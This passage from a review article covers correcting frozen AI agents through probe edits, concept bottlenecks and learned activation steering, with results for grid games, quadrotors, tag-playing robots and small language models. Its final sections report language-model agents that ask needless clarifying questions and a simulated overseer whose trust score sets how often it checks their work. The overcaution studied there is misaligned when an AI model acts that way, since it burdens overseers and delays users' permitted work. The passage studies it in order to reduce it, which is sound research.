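The 50% in the middle row is what we'd expect from a parent that takes a direct route without noticing obstacles. The shortest route between opposite corners takes eight moves and passes through seven cells before reaching the child's. The probability that all seven are clear is $0.9^7$, or about 48%.

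Correcting the parent's observation is the best case for editing in these experiments, because someone who sees only the obstacle can't choose the parent's route around it.

### An edit that travels in a message

To correct the child, the edit has to influence a different agent from the one it changes. In IC3Net, an agent's memory is an LSTM with two lists of 128 numbers each. The hidden state $h$ determines the agent's action and its messages, and the cell state carries information forward to later time steps. With only two agents, the message that the parent receives is

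$$m = C\,h_{\text{child}},$$

where $C$ is a matrix of weights that the agents learned in training. If an edit turns the child's hidden state into $h'_{\text{child}}$, the message becomes

$$m' = m + C\,(h'_{\text{child}} - h_{\text{child}}).$$

The agents developed this code themselves, and nobody has to decode it to use the edit. Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, with $(1, 0)$ for "left corner" and $(0, 1)$ for "right corner", and

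$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The child sends $(2, 1)$ for left and $(-1, 3)$ for right. An onlooker couldn't interpret either message, but a linear probe with weights $(-1, 1)$ can decode the corner from the child's hidden state. The smallest edit that raises the probe's logit from −1 to 1 changes the hidden state from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$. The child then sends $(-1, 3)$, and the parent has learned to go right when it receives that message.

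An episode with a successful edit would go as follows.

1. The child is in the upper right corner, but its observation gives the upper left. Its hidden state and cell state encode the wrong corner.
2. The program supplies the true location. One probe computes an edit to the hidden state, and another an edit to the cell state.
3. The child's network multiplies the edited hidden state by $C$ and sends the result.
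4. On the next time step, the parent's network adds this message to its encoded observation of its own surroundings and updates its memory.
5. The parent heads for the upper right corner, going around the obstacles it observes. Without the edit, it would have walked up to the upper left corner and waited there.
6. The child's LSTM computes its next state from the edited one. The program can repeat the edit in case the wrong location has survived somewhere in that state.

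In this layout, the parent can easily recover from heading towards the wrong corner. It needs eight moves and has 20 time steps, and walking up towards the wrong corner also starts a shortest route to the right one. A parent that got the corrected message only after four moves would have lost no time.

An edit can also fail because of the matrix $C$. If $C$ gave no weight to some of the numbers in the hidden state, editing those numbers could satisfy the probe without changing the message. Even a changed message has no effect if the receiver ignores it. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019) warns that the usual signs of an informative message don't show that another agent uses it, and recommends testing this by changing the message. The lost-child test does this indirectly. The edit changed what the child sent, and the parent went from never reaching the child to reaching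 it in most episodes.

However, the true location was the same corner every time, so the results don't show that an edit could direct the parent to any of the other cells. They also don't show that the parent understood "upper right", since it may have just responded to an unusual message by walking further. A better test would insert many different locations, including false ones, and check whether the parent goes to each. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) uses this kind of test on frozen language models that exchange vectors instead of text. It replaces one fact in the sender's context with a false one, leaving the rest unchanged, and checks whether the final answer reflects the false fact. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) adapts measures of sending and listening to language models from earlier work on small trained agents.

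### Repeated edits, gradient steps and dropout

The child gets no new information after the start, so its memory has to hold the location for the rest of the episode. Editing only the hidden state would correct the current message, but the next hidden state would depend partly on a cell state that still encoded the wrong corner. Tucker and colleagues therefore edited both states. With five teams, two kinds of state, five random starting points and ten dropout rates, they needed 500 probes for each agent.

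They compared editing the child at only the first time step, at the first two, and so on, and found that more edits always helped. This suggests that a single edit often left part of the old location in place, and that later LSTM updates partly restored it. With a dropout rate of 0.9, however, editing just the first two time steps brought success close to 80%, which fits the purpose of dropout.

A dropout rate of 0.9 worked well here but was too high at the junction, which is odd because in both cases the probe received only about 13 of 128 numbers at a time during training. The child's network may have had so little else to remember that any 13 numbers were enough to identify its location, while the car's network also had to encode its own position and choose an action. Tucker and colleagues did not test this explanation.

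When the program edited only one or two time steps, a little dropout led to less success than none, and rates had to exceed 0.5 before dropout helped. This is hard to explain if dropout only makes a probe read more copies of the location, because even a little should then help or at least do no harm. Tucker and colleagues call the pattern surprising and leave it unexplained. Edits stop when the probe's loss falls below 0.001, and with probes trained at different dropout rates, they may move the representation by different distances before reaching that point. The comparison may therefore mix the effect of dropout with the effect of edit length. Repeating it with edits of equal length would separate the two.

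For the parent that couldn't observe obstacles, the experiment compared different numbers of gradient steps. More steps helped at every dropout rate, especially between 0.1 and 0.8. Probes with dropout between 0.5 and 0.8 often did better than probes without it. This may be because extra steps with an ordinary probe can keep changing the same few numbers in the representation, while a dropout probe also changes others that the policy may use. The experiment didn't measure which numbers changed.

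### Correcting two agents at once

When both observations were false, the program wrote the child's location into the child's network and the obstacles into the parent's. The best result, 72%, came from probes with a dropout rate of 0.7.

Both edits must have contributed to this success. If only the parent's edit had worked, the parent would have walked safely to the wrong corner, and success would have stayed at 0%. If only the child's edit had worked, the parent would have headed for the right corner without noticing obstacles, and only about half the episodes would have succeeded. In most episodes, the parent's network combined its own edited memory with a message from the child's edited memory. Tucker and colleagues take this as a hint that edits can be combined.

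The result is a small but encouraging step towards teams in which different people can correct different agents. Both facts were true and concerned different things, so the tests don't cover two people who disagree about the same obstacle. They also don't measure whether errors build up as more agents are edited. Some loss is likely, because the success rate was somewhat lower with both faults than with the lost child alone.

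### How the simulated human helped

Tucker and colleagues write about humans interacting with the agents, but they report no human participants. A program copied the relevant part of the world's true state from the simulator into the edit.

This program did far more work than a person reasonably could. The child's location never changes, so a person could state it once and let the software repeat the edit. But the cells around the parent change with every move, so a person would have to supply 160 yes-or-no values per episode (eight cells over 20 time steps). A person would more likely point out one or two obstacles that the parent was about to hit, and the edit would then need a rule for the cells the person hadn't mentioned.

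The artificial faults also made the task easier because they produced inputs like those the agents had received throughout training, such as an empty road or a child in the upper left corner. The resulting representations were wrong but normal, so the edit only had to move them from one familiar state towards another. A dirty camera would be harder to correct because, as with noisy images, it also distorts information that the edit leaves alone.

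An obvious alternative was to correct the observations themselves. In these worlds they are short lists of locations and blocked cells, and the program had the correct values for the entries it had falsified. If it had restored them, the agents would have received the same inputs as in ordinary episodes, where the cars almost never collided and the parent always found the child. Correcting the input would thus have matched the edits at the junction and clearly beaten the 80% and 72% in the grid. Tucker and colleagues don't include this comparison. Their grid results are best read as preparation for work on networks that take camera images, where a person can't easily put the missing car back into the input.

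People have played games closely similar to both, but they used the agents' messages and made no edits. Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams*, trained agents to choose their messages from a small set of learned vectors. In a parent-child game on a 9×9 grid, the agents settled on nine messages, each for a different patch of the grid, with similar messages for nearby patches. People then took the place of one agent and had to work out what the messages meant over 20 trials in each role.

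Karten and colleagues kept results from 76 people after excluding incomplete or inattentive sessions. When a person played the child and sent one of these messages, the parent agent took 13.1 steps on average, compared with 14.5 when the code had no such spatial order. People chose messages faster with practice, but the human-agent team's results did not visibly improve from trial to trial. With an edit, people would not need to learn the messages, because they could name the location and the probe and the child's network would produce the message.

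In the junction game, 126 people each drove a car that couldn't see the others. The screen turned messages from the other cars into warning signs for cells that were probably occupied. People got through without a collision in 75% to 80% of trials, depending on how often the other cars sent messages. Agent-only teams managed 93% to 96% at a similar junction. The warnings were uncertain, so people weren't responsible for every collision, but the gap is reason to doubt that a real person would match the simulated human's 99%. People also took about a second for each decision, which is slow if an edit has to be renewed at every time step.

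### Later edits to frozen agents

Few researchers have followed up this work. Three years later, in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) still treated steering agent teams through their activations mainly as future research. They suggested using it to make agents more cooperative or to share goals among them, and proposed causal interventions to work out what learned messages mean.

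The results in the parent-child grid may not hold for other agents. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) used probes to edit the hidden and cell states of a single agent, a network that solves box-pushing puzzles. Most of the probes predicted their properties accurately, but editing with them had little effect on what the agent did. Only the probe for the direction in which each box would move had a strong effect. The probe for the direction in which the agent itself would move had a mild effect, even though that direction sounds closer to the agent's next action.

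The largest later test on a team, *Latent Activation Editing* (Das, Chiu and colleagues, 2025), used a frozen policy that flies eight small quadrotors through a simulated room full of obstacles. Each drone's network encodes the drone's own motion, its nearest neighbours and the nearby obstacles in 30 numbers. A classifier monitors these numbers for signs of an approaching collision. When it flags three time steps in a row, a second network replaces the numbers for neighbours and obstacles with a prediction of what they would be ten steps later on the way to a crash. The policy then reacts as if the danger were closer than it is, and turns away earlier.

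The edit deliberately exaggerates what the drone's network has already encoded instead of supplying a fact that the drone has missed, so it is almost the reverse of a correction. But it gives some idea of what edits can do outside a grid world. In 2,600 situations where the unedited policy had collided at least once, the edits reduced total collisions from 5,623 to 583, and 2,175 of the flights had no collisions. In demonstrations with real drones, the edits prevented collisions that occurred without them, and they took less than a millisecond to compute.

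Testing edits on situations in which the policy had crashed makes any edit look better, since even a random change would avoid some of those crashes. Several cruder edits did reduce collisions by a third to a half. The main method's far better result is harder to explain by this selection, and its advantage persisted in a noisy version of the simulator, where the unedited policy also had new chances to avoid a crash.

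As at the junction, avoiding collisions is only part of the task. The share of drones that reached their goal without a collision rose only from 58% to 64%. Since about 84% of the flights had no collisions, at least roughly a fifth of the drones avoided collisions but didn't reach their goal.

Das and colleagues also found that replacing all 30 numbers, including those for the drone's own motion, raised collisions to 67,951, about twelve times as many as with no edit. Predicting 30 steps ahead instead of ten led to 60,547 collisions. The grid worlds could hardly reveal this danger, because an agent in a grid can recover from a wrong step, while a drone may lose control if its network misrepresents its speed. A person's statement about an obstacle should therefore change only the part of the representation that concerns obstacles, and a probe's gradient doesn't guarantee this. The separation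 was possible in this policy because the network is designed to keep the drone's own motion apart from its surroundings up to the edited layer. The network mixes them one layer later, and editing there gave even worse results. *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026) also edits a frozen policy for a team of quadrotors, but learns from reward which edits to make.

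## Agents trained to have correctable concepts

Edits to an ordinary agent work only if the probe happens to read numbers that the policy uses. Developers can avoid this by training the agent to base its decisions on named concepts from the start, which makes the policy a concept bottleneck model. After training, a person can correct the frozen agent by overwriting a concept's value, with no probe or gradient step.

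### From observation to action

Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call such an agent a concept policy model. Its first layers turn an observation into a representation $x$. A concept layer $c$ predicts the named concepts from $x$, and the last layers $f$ choose an action. Some versions add a residual layer $r$, which passes on information that the concepts leave out:

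$$a = f(c(x), r(x)).$$

A correction replaces the predicted concepts $c(x)$ with stated values $\bar{c}$, and the agent takes the action $f(\bar{c}, r(x))$.

Suppose the car at the intersection has two concepts, "car nearby" and "distance to the crossing". It predicts a 5% probability of a nearby car and a distance of one cell, and $f$ returns "go". The person changes the 5% to 100%, and $f$ returns "stop", as it learned to do in training when a car was nearby and the crossing was one cell away. As with a probe edit, the software has to repeat the correction at every time step until the other car has gone. If there is a residual that also encodes an empty road, the car may still drive on.

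Zabounidis and colleagues trained their agents with the usual reward plus a penalty for wrong concept predictions, and a program supplied the true concepts throughout training. They also used whitening, which removes correlations between the residual and the concepts but may still leave some concept information in the residual. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023) warns that an improvement after true corrections doesn't prove that the residual is free of this information. On bird images, whitening and a rival technique did about equally well with true corrections but very differently with false ones. Developers should therefore test an agent with false concept values too, and check that its behaviour changes accordingly.

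### Robots that play tag

Zabounidis and colleagues tested their agents in a game of tag between two teams. The attackers try to reach a goal, and the defenders try to tag them or hold them off until time runs out. Only the defenders learned, while the attackers swept left, swept right or moved at random. The five concepts were:

- whether an opponent is within tagging range;
- which strategy the attackers are following;
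- which opponent to pursue;
- the direction of each opponent;
- the distance to each opponent.

One model used all five concepts and no residual, while another used only the first three plus a residual. After training in simulation, the defenders also played with real wheeled robots without further training. The table gives their win rates before and after a program corrected every wrong concept at every time step.

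| Game | Ordinary policy | Concepts only: before | Concepts only: after | With residual: before | With residual: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 2 against 2 | 19% | 83% | 84% | 51% | 55% |
| Simulation, 3 against 3 | 16% | 74% | 80% | 55% | 57% |
| Simulation, 5 against 5 | 31% | 78% | 86% | 32% | 40% |
| Robots, 2 against 2 | 35% | 25% | 95% | 10% | 0% |

In the smallest simulated game, the concepts-only model already predicted its concepts well, so correcting them helped little. On the robots, its predictions of direction became useless. The mean squared error rose from 0.10 to 3.48, or from a typical error of 18 degrees to one of 107. With every concept corrected, the defenders won 95% of their 20 games, compared with 25% without corrections. The later layers evidently still worked on the robots, and the failure was in predicting the concepts.

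A motion-capture system was already giving the agents everyone's positions and headings, and a few lines of code could have calculated direction and distance from these. For these two concepts, the corrections fixed a calculation that the network did badly, but added no information beyond what the agents had observed. A person could not have supplied the corrections, because each defender had 13 concept values to check at every time step.

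A person could more plausibly call out the other three concepts, for example "they're coming from the left". Correcting only those three on the robots gave a win rate of 20%, slightly lower than with no corrections. Correcting only direction and distance gave 80%, and correcting everything except the strategy gave 60%. Zabounidis and colleagues suggest reasons why the extra corrections lowered the win rate from 80% to 60%, but that is a difference of four wins in 20 games and could easily be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the rise from 60% to 95% when the program also corrected the strategy. A person's remark about the attackers' plan may therefore be useful if software already corrects direction and distance.

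The model with a residual had no concepts for direction and distance, so any errors about them stayed in the residual, where the program couldn't correct them. More generally, Verghese and colleagues point out that if a classifier's task depends on something outside the concept set, correcting every named concept is still only a partial correction.

Computing concepts in separate steps could make partial corrections more consistent. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes single agents that first extract objects, then compute relations between them, and then choose an action. If a person corrected an object's position, the agent could recompute the distances that depend on it.

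Zabounidis and colleagues also checked whether the concepts meant what their names suggest. When they set the strategy to "left" in simulation, the defenders moved left, and when they set "within range" to true, the defenders tried to tag much more often. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) uses similar interventions to find out whether a team has learned to coordinate and whether some agents are leaving the work to others.

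### Training with fewer labels

A simulator can supply the true concepts for every state an agent visits, but on a real road someone would have to label them. Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024), in *LICORICE*, adapted the concept policy model to single agents and found that it used between 1 and 15 million labelled states per environment. Their own method, LICORICE, reached similar rewards with 300 to 5,000. It repeats four steps:

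1. Run the current policy and keep a random selection of the states it visits, so that they aren't nearly identical.
2. Train several concept predictors on the labels collected so far, and request labels for the states on which they disagree most.
3. Train the agent's concept layer on all the labels, then freeze it.
4. Train the rest of the policy by reinforcement learning, and return to the first step, because a better policy reaches new kinds of states.

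Each label gives a value for every concept in one state. In DoorKey, a grid game in which the agent needs a key to open a door, 300 labels with 12 concepts each contain 3,600 values. A person who spent three seconds on each value would need three hours. In the main experiments, the labels came from the games' software. When GPT-4o, a model from 2024, supplied the labels, the agents reached 83% and 88% of the maximum reward in two grid games but less than 25% in the other three environments. Newer models may well be better at labelling.

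To test corrections, Ye and colleagues corrupted the concept predictions. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each concept. In three other environments, they changed each concept with a probability of 20%. The reward fell considerably, then recovered as a program restored the true values one concept at a time. In DoorKey, correcting only whether the door was open could change the agent's action.

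This is an easier test than the move to real robots, because removing the noise returned the policy to familiar conditions. The program also corrected the most useful concepts first, and a person wouldn't know that order.

### Choosing which concepts to include

Labels are wasted on concepts that make no difference to the agent's decisions. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore select concepts automatically from a longer list. Their method, DRS, starts from an ordinary trained policy and its action values $Q(s,a)$, which estimate the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The distance between two states is the largest difference in value for any action:

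$$D(s,s') = \max_a |Q(s,a) - Q(s',a)|.$$

Suppose "go" is worth 1 on an empty road and 0 when another car is coming, while "stop" is worth 0.9 in both cases. The distance between the two states is 1. Without the concept "car nearby", the agent can't tell them apart and must act the same way in both. The other car's colour doesn't affect any action's value, so leaving it out doesn't make the agent's choices worse. Given a maximum number of concepts, DRS looks for the set that leaves the smallest total distance between states the agent can't tell apart. It also requires the set to separate most pairs of states in which the original policy acts differently.

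Raman and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward the agent can lose. If $\epsilon$ is the largest distance between two states that share the same concept values, the loss is at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ determines how much future rewards count. The limit is too loose to be of much practical use. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, it is 200, but an agent that earns at most 1 per step can collect at most 100 in total.

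In their experiments, Raman and colleagues had a program correct a random half of the selected concepts, then compared the resulting rewards with those of agents whose concepts were selected by other methods.

| Environment | Lead of DRS over the alternatives after corrections |
|---|---|
| CartPole | 40% |
| MiniGrid (the key-and-door game) | 87% |
| Pong | 4% |
| Boxing | 0.5% |

These leads are over other ways of selecting concepts, so they don't measure the gains from the corrections. DRS also had the highest reward in all four environments before any correction, so part of each lead comes from starting with a better agent. For CartPole, Raman and colleagues also report that the corrections themselves added 7% with half the concepts corrected and 30% with three quarters. The corrections were always right, and in the other three environments they had cut training short to leave more errors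 to correct.

A variant of DRS accounts for the concept predictors' error rates when it selects concepts. It sometimes did worse after corrections, because it had chosen concepts to suit error rates that the corrections then changed. The best concepts for an agent working alone may therefore differ from the best ones for an agent that a person will correct.

### Concepts that nobody named

Some methods dispense with labels and let the agents develop their own concepts. Ge, Zhu and Chen (2025), in *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced one called CMQ. In this kind of training, each agent learns values for its own actions, and a mixing network combines them into a value for the whole team. CMQ adds 16 "cooperation concepts" to the mixing network. For each concept $k$, the network computes one value for when the concept is present and another for when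 it is absent, and weights them by the predicted probability $p_k$:

$$\hat{Q}_k = p_k Q_k^{+} + (1 - p_k) Q_k^{-}.$$

The team's value is a weighted sum of these results, plus a term that depends on the state of the game. If the network predicts $p_k = 0.1$ but an expert knows the concept is present, the expert can set $p_k$ to 1. With $Q_k^{+} = 8$ and $Q_k^{-} = 2$, this raises $\hat{Q}_k$ from 2.6 to 8. CMQ also overwrites some probabilities at random during training to prepare the network for such corrections.

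On the hardest maps of the strategy game StarCraft II, CMQ's average win rates were nearly 20% higher than those of earlier methods. But Ge and colleagues report no measured gain from correcting a concept, and the design makes one unlikely. The training objective they give contains no concept labels, so people have to work out afterwards what each concept means before they can say whether it is present. The mixing network is also designed for training. During play, each agent chooses the action with the highest value according to its own network, so a correction in the mixing network changes the estimate of the team's value but not what the agents do.

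Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Local Views*, moved the concepts into the agents' own value functions, where they do affect actions. Their method, ELV, learns 16 concepts without labels and names them afterwards, by measuring which part of the observation each one does most to reconstruct. On a StarCraft map with three allied units against five enemies, the trained team won all ten of its test games. Sun and colleagues then fixed one concept's probability at 0 or 1 for entire games, with ten games per setting. They did this for 11 concepts, including these:

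| Name assigned afterwards | Win rate with the concept fixed at 0 | Win rate with the concept fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy 3 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| The agent's own state | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Enemy 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Direction of movement | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Last action | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Teammate 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

In all 22 settings, the win rate fell from 1.00 to between 0.00 and 0.90. With only ten games per setting, a rate of 0.90 is indistinguishable from no effect, but a fall to 0.00 can't be chance, so some of these concepts do influence what the agents do.

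That doesn't make them useful controls. A correction sets a concept to its true value when the agent has it wrong, but this experiment held concepts at fixed values whether or not those values were right. The team was also already winning every game, so the experiment could only show whether the changes made it worse. It's also unclear what setting "enemy 3" to 1 would mean. It could mean that the enemy is alive, visible, close or worth attacking. Sun and colleagues tracked the "enemy 1" concept through one game. Its activation dropped when that enemy died, which supports the name, but it had also fallen earlier as the enemy moved away.

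To test control, an experimenter would hide an enemy from an agent, set the matching concept to the value it has when the agent can see that enemy, and check whether the team wins more often than it does without the correction.

*Prism* (Pravetz, 2026) is another case in which editing a representation changes an agent's behavior but the representation has no clear meaning. It sorts the representations of an agent that plays Go on a 7×7 board into 64 groups, and a new policy chooses moves from the group number alone. Replacing the group number with another changed the move in 69.4% of 2,500 tests, which is unsurprising because the policy has no other input. A player who knows that a stone is in danger still cannot tell which of the 64 numbers to enter.

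### Built-in concepts or later edits

Built-in concepts used to require far more labels than probes do, but LICORICE has largely removed that difference, since its 300 to 5,000 labelled states are within the range that probes need. However, a probe can be trained after the agent is finished, while LICORICE needs someone to supply labels at intervals during training, as the agent reaches new situations.

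Unlike adding a probe, training an agent to use concepts can change its performance before any correction. This effect is harder to judge. In the tag simulations, the concepts-only agents did much better than the ordinary ones, but the ordinary policy was a weak opponent. On the robots, the ordinary policy drove in circles while constantly trying to tag, and still won more often than the uncorrected concept agents. Ye and colleagues measured LICORICE against a policy trained on the true concepts, so their scores of nearly 100% don't compare it with an unrestricted policy. A poor set of concepts can greatly reduce performance. With only two concepts in CartPole, Raman and colleagues got no more than 38% of the maximum reward. Prism's bottleneck didn't measurably reduce performance in Go, but the same procedure did no better than random play in the video game Breakout.

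Built-in concepts without a residual are clearly more reliable in principle than probe edits, because the later layers have no other source of information and must use the corrected value. The Sokoban agent showed that a probe edit doesn't guarantee this. A residual weakens the guarantee for built-in concepts, and even when the corrected value is used, a partial correction can do harm, as in classifiers. The two approaches were tested in different games, so the results don't show which works better in practice. The corrections also came from programs that always gave the right answer, not from people. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a dissertation, names studies with people as the most pressing next step for concept bottlenecks in reinforcement learning.

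Later edits are better suited to properties nobody thought of during training. Suppose developers gave a driving agent concepts for cars and pedestrians, and electric scooters then become common. If the agent has no residual, a person can only report a scooter as something else, such as a pedestrian, until the developers add a concept and retrain the policy. With an ordinary agent, the developers can train a new probe for scooters, which will help if the network already encodes scooters and reacts to them. An agent with a residual could combine built-in concepts for the facts developers expect people to correct with probes on the residual for the rest.

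## Steering robot policies and language-model agents

A probe edit can only correct a property that the network already encodes. For example, a robot policy that has never had to avoid surveillance cameras has no "camera nearby" property for a person to change. Three of the researchers who had edited a frozen quadrotor policy to prevent collisions later developed closed-loop affine activation editing (CLAE), which can handle such cases. In this method, described in *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing*, a second policy learns by trial and error which edits make the frozen one behave as required.

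### How CLAE chooses an edit

The task is again to fly eight quadrotors past obstacles, with each running its own copy of the frozen policy. CLAE edits a layer of only 30 numbers, the first to combine information about the quadrotor itself, its two nearest neighbours and the obstacles.

CLAE doesn't change the 30 numbers directly. The researchers first train a sparse autoencoder, a network with two parts. The encoder $E$ turns a representation $z$ into a list of features, most of which are zero for any given input, and the decoder $D$ turns the features back into a representation. Training minimises

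$$\lVert z - D(E(z)) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert E(z) \rVert_1,$$

where the first term penalises errors in the reconstruction and the second keeps the features sparse. The hope is that each feature stands for something more specific than the original numbers do. For each behaviour they want, the researchers select the features that correlate most consistently with measurements from recorded flights, such as velocity or the spacing between robots.

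At every time step, each quadrotor then goes through the same loop.

1. The first layers of the frozen policy turn the observation into a representation, and the encoder turns that into features $\ell_j$.
2. The steering policy receives the selected features, its own previous edit and information about the task. It returns a gain $m_j$ and an offset $c_j$ for each selected feature.
3. Each selected feature becomes $\ell'_j = m_j \ell_j + c_j$, and the others stay as they were.
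4. The decoder turns the features back into a representation, and the frozen layers compute the thrust of each rotor.
5. The quadrotor moves, so the next observation already reflects the effect of the edit.

A feature with the value 0.2 becomes 0.65 when it is multiplied by a gain of 3 and an offset of 0.05 is added. A feature at zero stays at zero whatever its gain, so only an offset can activate it. Reinforcement learning trains the steering policy by rewarding the desired behaviour and penalising crashes. Each new behaviour needs its own steering policy.

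### Speed, formation and cameras

The researchers tested three behaviours, each in 1,000 simulated rooms. In the first, every quadrotor had to match a changing target velocity. In the second, two groups of four had to fly in squares with half-metre sides. In the third, the quadrotors had to stay out of view of three cameras. For comparison, the table includes the smallest edit for a linear probe.

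| Behaviour | Measure (lower is better) | No edit | Linear probe edit | CLAE | Flights without collisions, no edit and CLAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity | Error in metres per second | 0.322 | 0.294 | 0.085 | 99.0% and 98.7% |
| Formation | Relative error in distances within the square | 0.280 | 0.315 | 0.086 | 99.5% and 98.5% |
| Cameras | Sightings per flight | 3,597 | Not tested | 1,151 | 99.1% and 96.5% |

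The share of quadrotors that reached their goals safely changed by only about one percentage point in each task. This is a clear improvement on the earlier collision edits, after which many quadrotors avoided crashing but never reached their goals.

The probe edit barely helped with velocity and made the formations worse. Its designers fit it to recorded flights, so it doesn't account for how an edit changes what the robot observes next. For the square formation, the frozen policy also lacks information because it observes only two of its three teammates. CLAE's steering policy received the positions and velocities of all three. This extra information can't fully explain CLAE's lead, because a policy that adjusts the rotor commands directly had the same information and reward but reduced the formation error only to 0.247.

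The results depended heavily on what was edited. When the steering policy could change all 30 numbers of the representation, the formation error rose to 0.797 and only 13% of the quadrotors reached their goals. Using only offsets kept the error almost as low as CLAE's, but nearly a quarter of the flights had a collision. Using only gains changed almost nothing. Fine-tuning the frozen policy's weights lowered the formation error to 0.199, a reduction less than half as large as CLAE's, and made collisions more common.

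The camera task comes closest to giving a network a fact it missed. The frozen policy has no input for cameras, so the researchers gave the steering policy nine numbers describing the distance to the nearest monitored area, and the steering policy learned to turn them into edits that change the route. Software supplied those numbers, but a person could in principle mark cameras on a map instead. This takes much more preparation than a probe, because each new kind of fact needs a simulator, a reward and a round of training. The reward also determines what the robots give up. In one room where cameras covered most of the space, the quadrotors always stayed out of view, but some of them stopped short of their goals.

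The researchers also ran the formation task on four real quadrotors. Each one ran the whole system on board, without further training. In the flights they show, the edited group stayed together around an obstacle that split the unedited group. These flights were demonstrations, and the researchers didn't measure success rates. CLAE limits the size of each gain and offset, but this doesn't guarantee that the edited system is safe or stable.

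### Agents that ask needless questions

CLAE needs a reward that a program can compute at every step. For an agent that handles someone's documents, often the only available signal is that a supervisor had to step in. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) used such interventions to find out what to edit inside language models.

Their agent receives a one-line request, such as "Ship the Sam draft now", and a list of three items. It must either act on one item or ask a single question. Every request appears twice in the same words, once with a list in which only one item fits, so a question is needless, and once with a list that makes the request ambiguous, so a question is useful.

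A fixed rule with access to the correct item acts as the supervisor. It marks needless questions as failures and supplies the correct action. An independent annotator judged 60 episodes and agreed closely with the rule (κ = 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

The method requires models that sometimes ask needless questions and sometimes act, because the probes learn from the difference between the two. Only five of 13 model families qualified. The others always asked, never asked or couldn't keep to the reply format. When the request was clear, four of the five asked a question 84% to 90% of the time, and the fifth, Phi-4, did so 36% of the time.

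For each model, the researchers trained a probe to predict from the representation just before the reply whether the model would ask. They then set the projection on the probe's direction to a fixed value at that one position. If $\mu_{\text{ask}}$ and $\mu_{\text{act}}$ are the average projections before needless questions and before actions, the milder dose sets the projection to $\mu_{\text{act}}$, and the stronger dose sets it to

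$$m = \mu_{\text{act}} + (\mu_{\text{act}} - \mu_{\text{ask}}).$$

With averages of −1 and 1, the milder dose is 1 and the stronger is 3. The table shows the share of needless questions that each dose turned into actions, in cases held out from training.

| Model | Weights | Needless questions tested | Milder dose | Stronger dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 76 | 12% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 74 | 20% | 97% |
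| OLMo 3 | 7 billion | 79 | 20% | 72% |
| Mistral Nemo | 12 billion | 81 | 16% | 95% |
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 24 | 75% | 100% |

These figures compare the probabilities of the first word of each kind of reply. When the edited Qwen model wrote full replies, 95% contained an action on the right item.

In four of the five models, setting the projection to a value typical of acting was usually not enough to make the model act. The edit had to go past that value, probably because the rest of the representation still made a question more likely. The best layer varied from 55% to 81% of the way through the network, so developers would have to search for it in each model.

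As a control, the researchers edited random directions at the same layers, which changed no decisions. This control is weak because they ran it only at the milder strength, and because the two groups have nearly the same average along a random direction, so the edit hardly moved the representation. The control rules out a software fault, but not the possibility that any equally large change would have worked. The high share of correct actions is better evidence, since random damage would rarely lead to the right item.

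### A correct belief that didn't change the decision

When a model asks a needless question, a supervisor's natural correction would be "this request is clear". To test whether the models already represented this, Zavattari and colleagues trained a second probe to predict whether a request was ambiguous. In four of the five models, the probe firmly classified requests as clear even when the model asked a needless question. For the Qwen model, the average logit was −2.22 before needless questions and −2.65 before actions, where negative values mean "clear". These four models already represented the requests as clear, so that correction would have added little.

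Editing this belief had almost no effect in the two models where the researchers tried it in both directions. Setting it to "clearly unambiguous" removed at most one of 74 needless questions from the Qwen model and none of 76 from the Gemma model. Setting it to "ambiguous" in cases where the models had acted produced no questions in 13 cases for Qwen and one in 12 for Gemma. With so few cases, the true rates could be as high as 23% and 35%. The decision to ask may depend on a copy of the belief that this probe didn't find, as may be true of other properties that a probe can read but that seem not to affect the network's output.

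Unlike the other four models, Phi-4 seems to have asked needless questions when it was less certain. Its average logit was −12 before those questions and −41 before actions. Improving its judgement of ambiguity might therefore help, while in the other four models the fault lies in the step from judgement to decision.

This limits what a person can achieve by stating facts. In these models, the useful edit changes the decision itself, so it is more like overriding the output than telling the model about a car it missed.

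### The gate and the overseer's burden

Applying the edit to every request would also suppress useful questions. Zavattari and colleagues therefore added a gate that triggers the edit only when the belief probe's output is "clear" and the behaviour probe predicts a question. The edit happens once, just before the model begins its reply.

They tested the gate on the Qwen model with three billion weights, using 200 new requests in each of three runs. A simulated overseer with limited attention checked some of the episodes. It kept a trust score $t$, which started at 0.5, and checked each episode with probability $1 - t$. A failure reset the score to 0, and each successful episode it checked raised the score by 0.1, up to 0.95. If the overseer checks $W$ of $N$ episodes and has to intervene in $I$ of them, the burden is

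$$B = \frac{W + 2I}{N}.$$

Suppose it checks 160 of 200 episodes and intervenes in 70, so the burden is $(160 + 140)/200 = 1.5$. If an edit reduces the checks to 50 and the interventions to 5, the burden falls by 80%, to 0.3.

For comparison, the researchers left the model unedited and added an instruction not to ask unnecessary questions.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions, no change | 67 | 65 | 72 |
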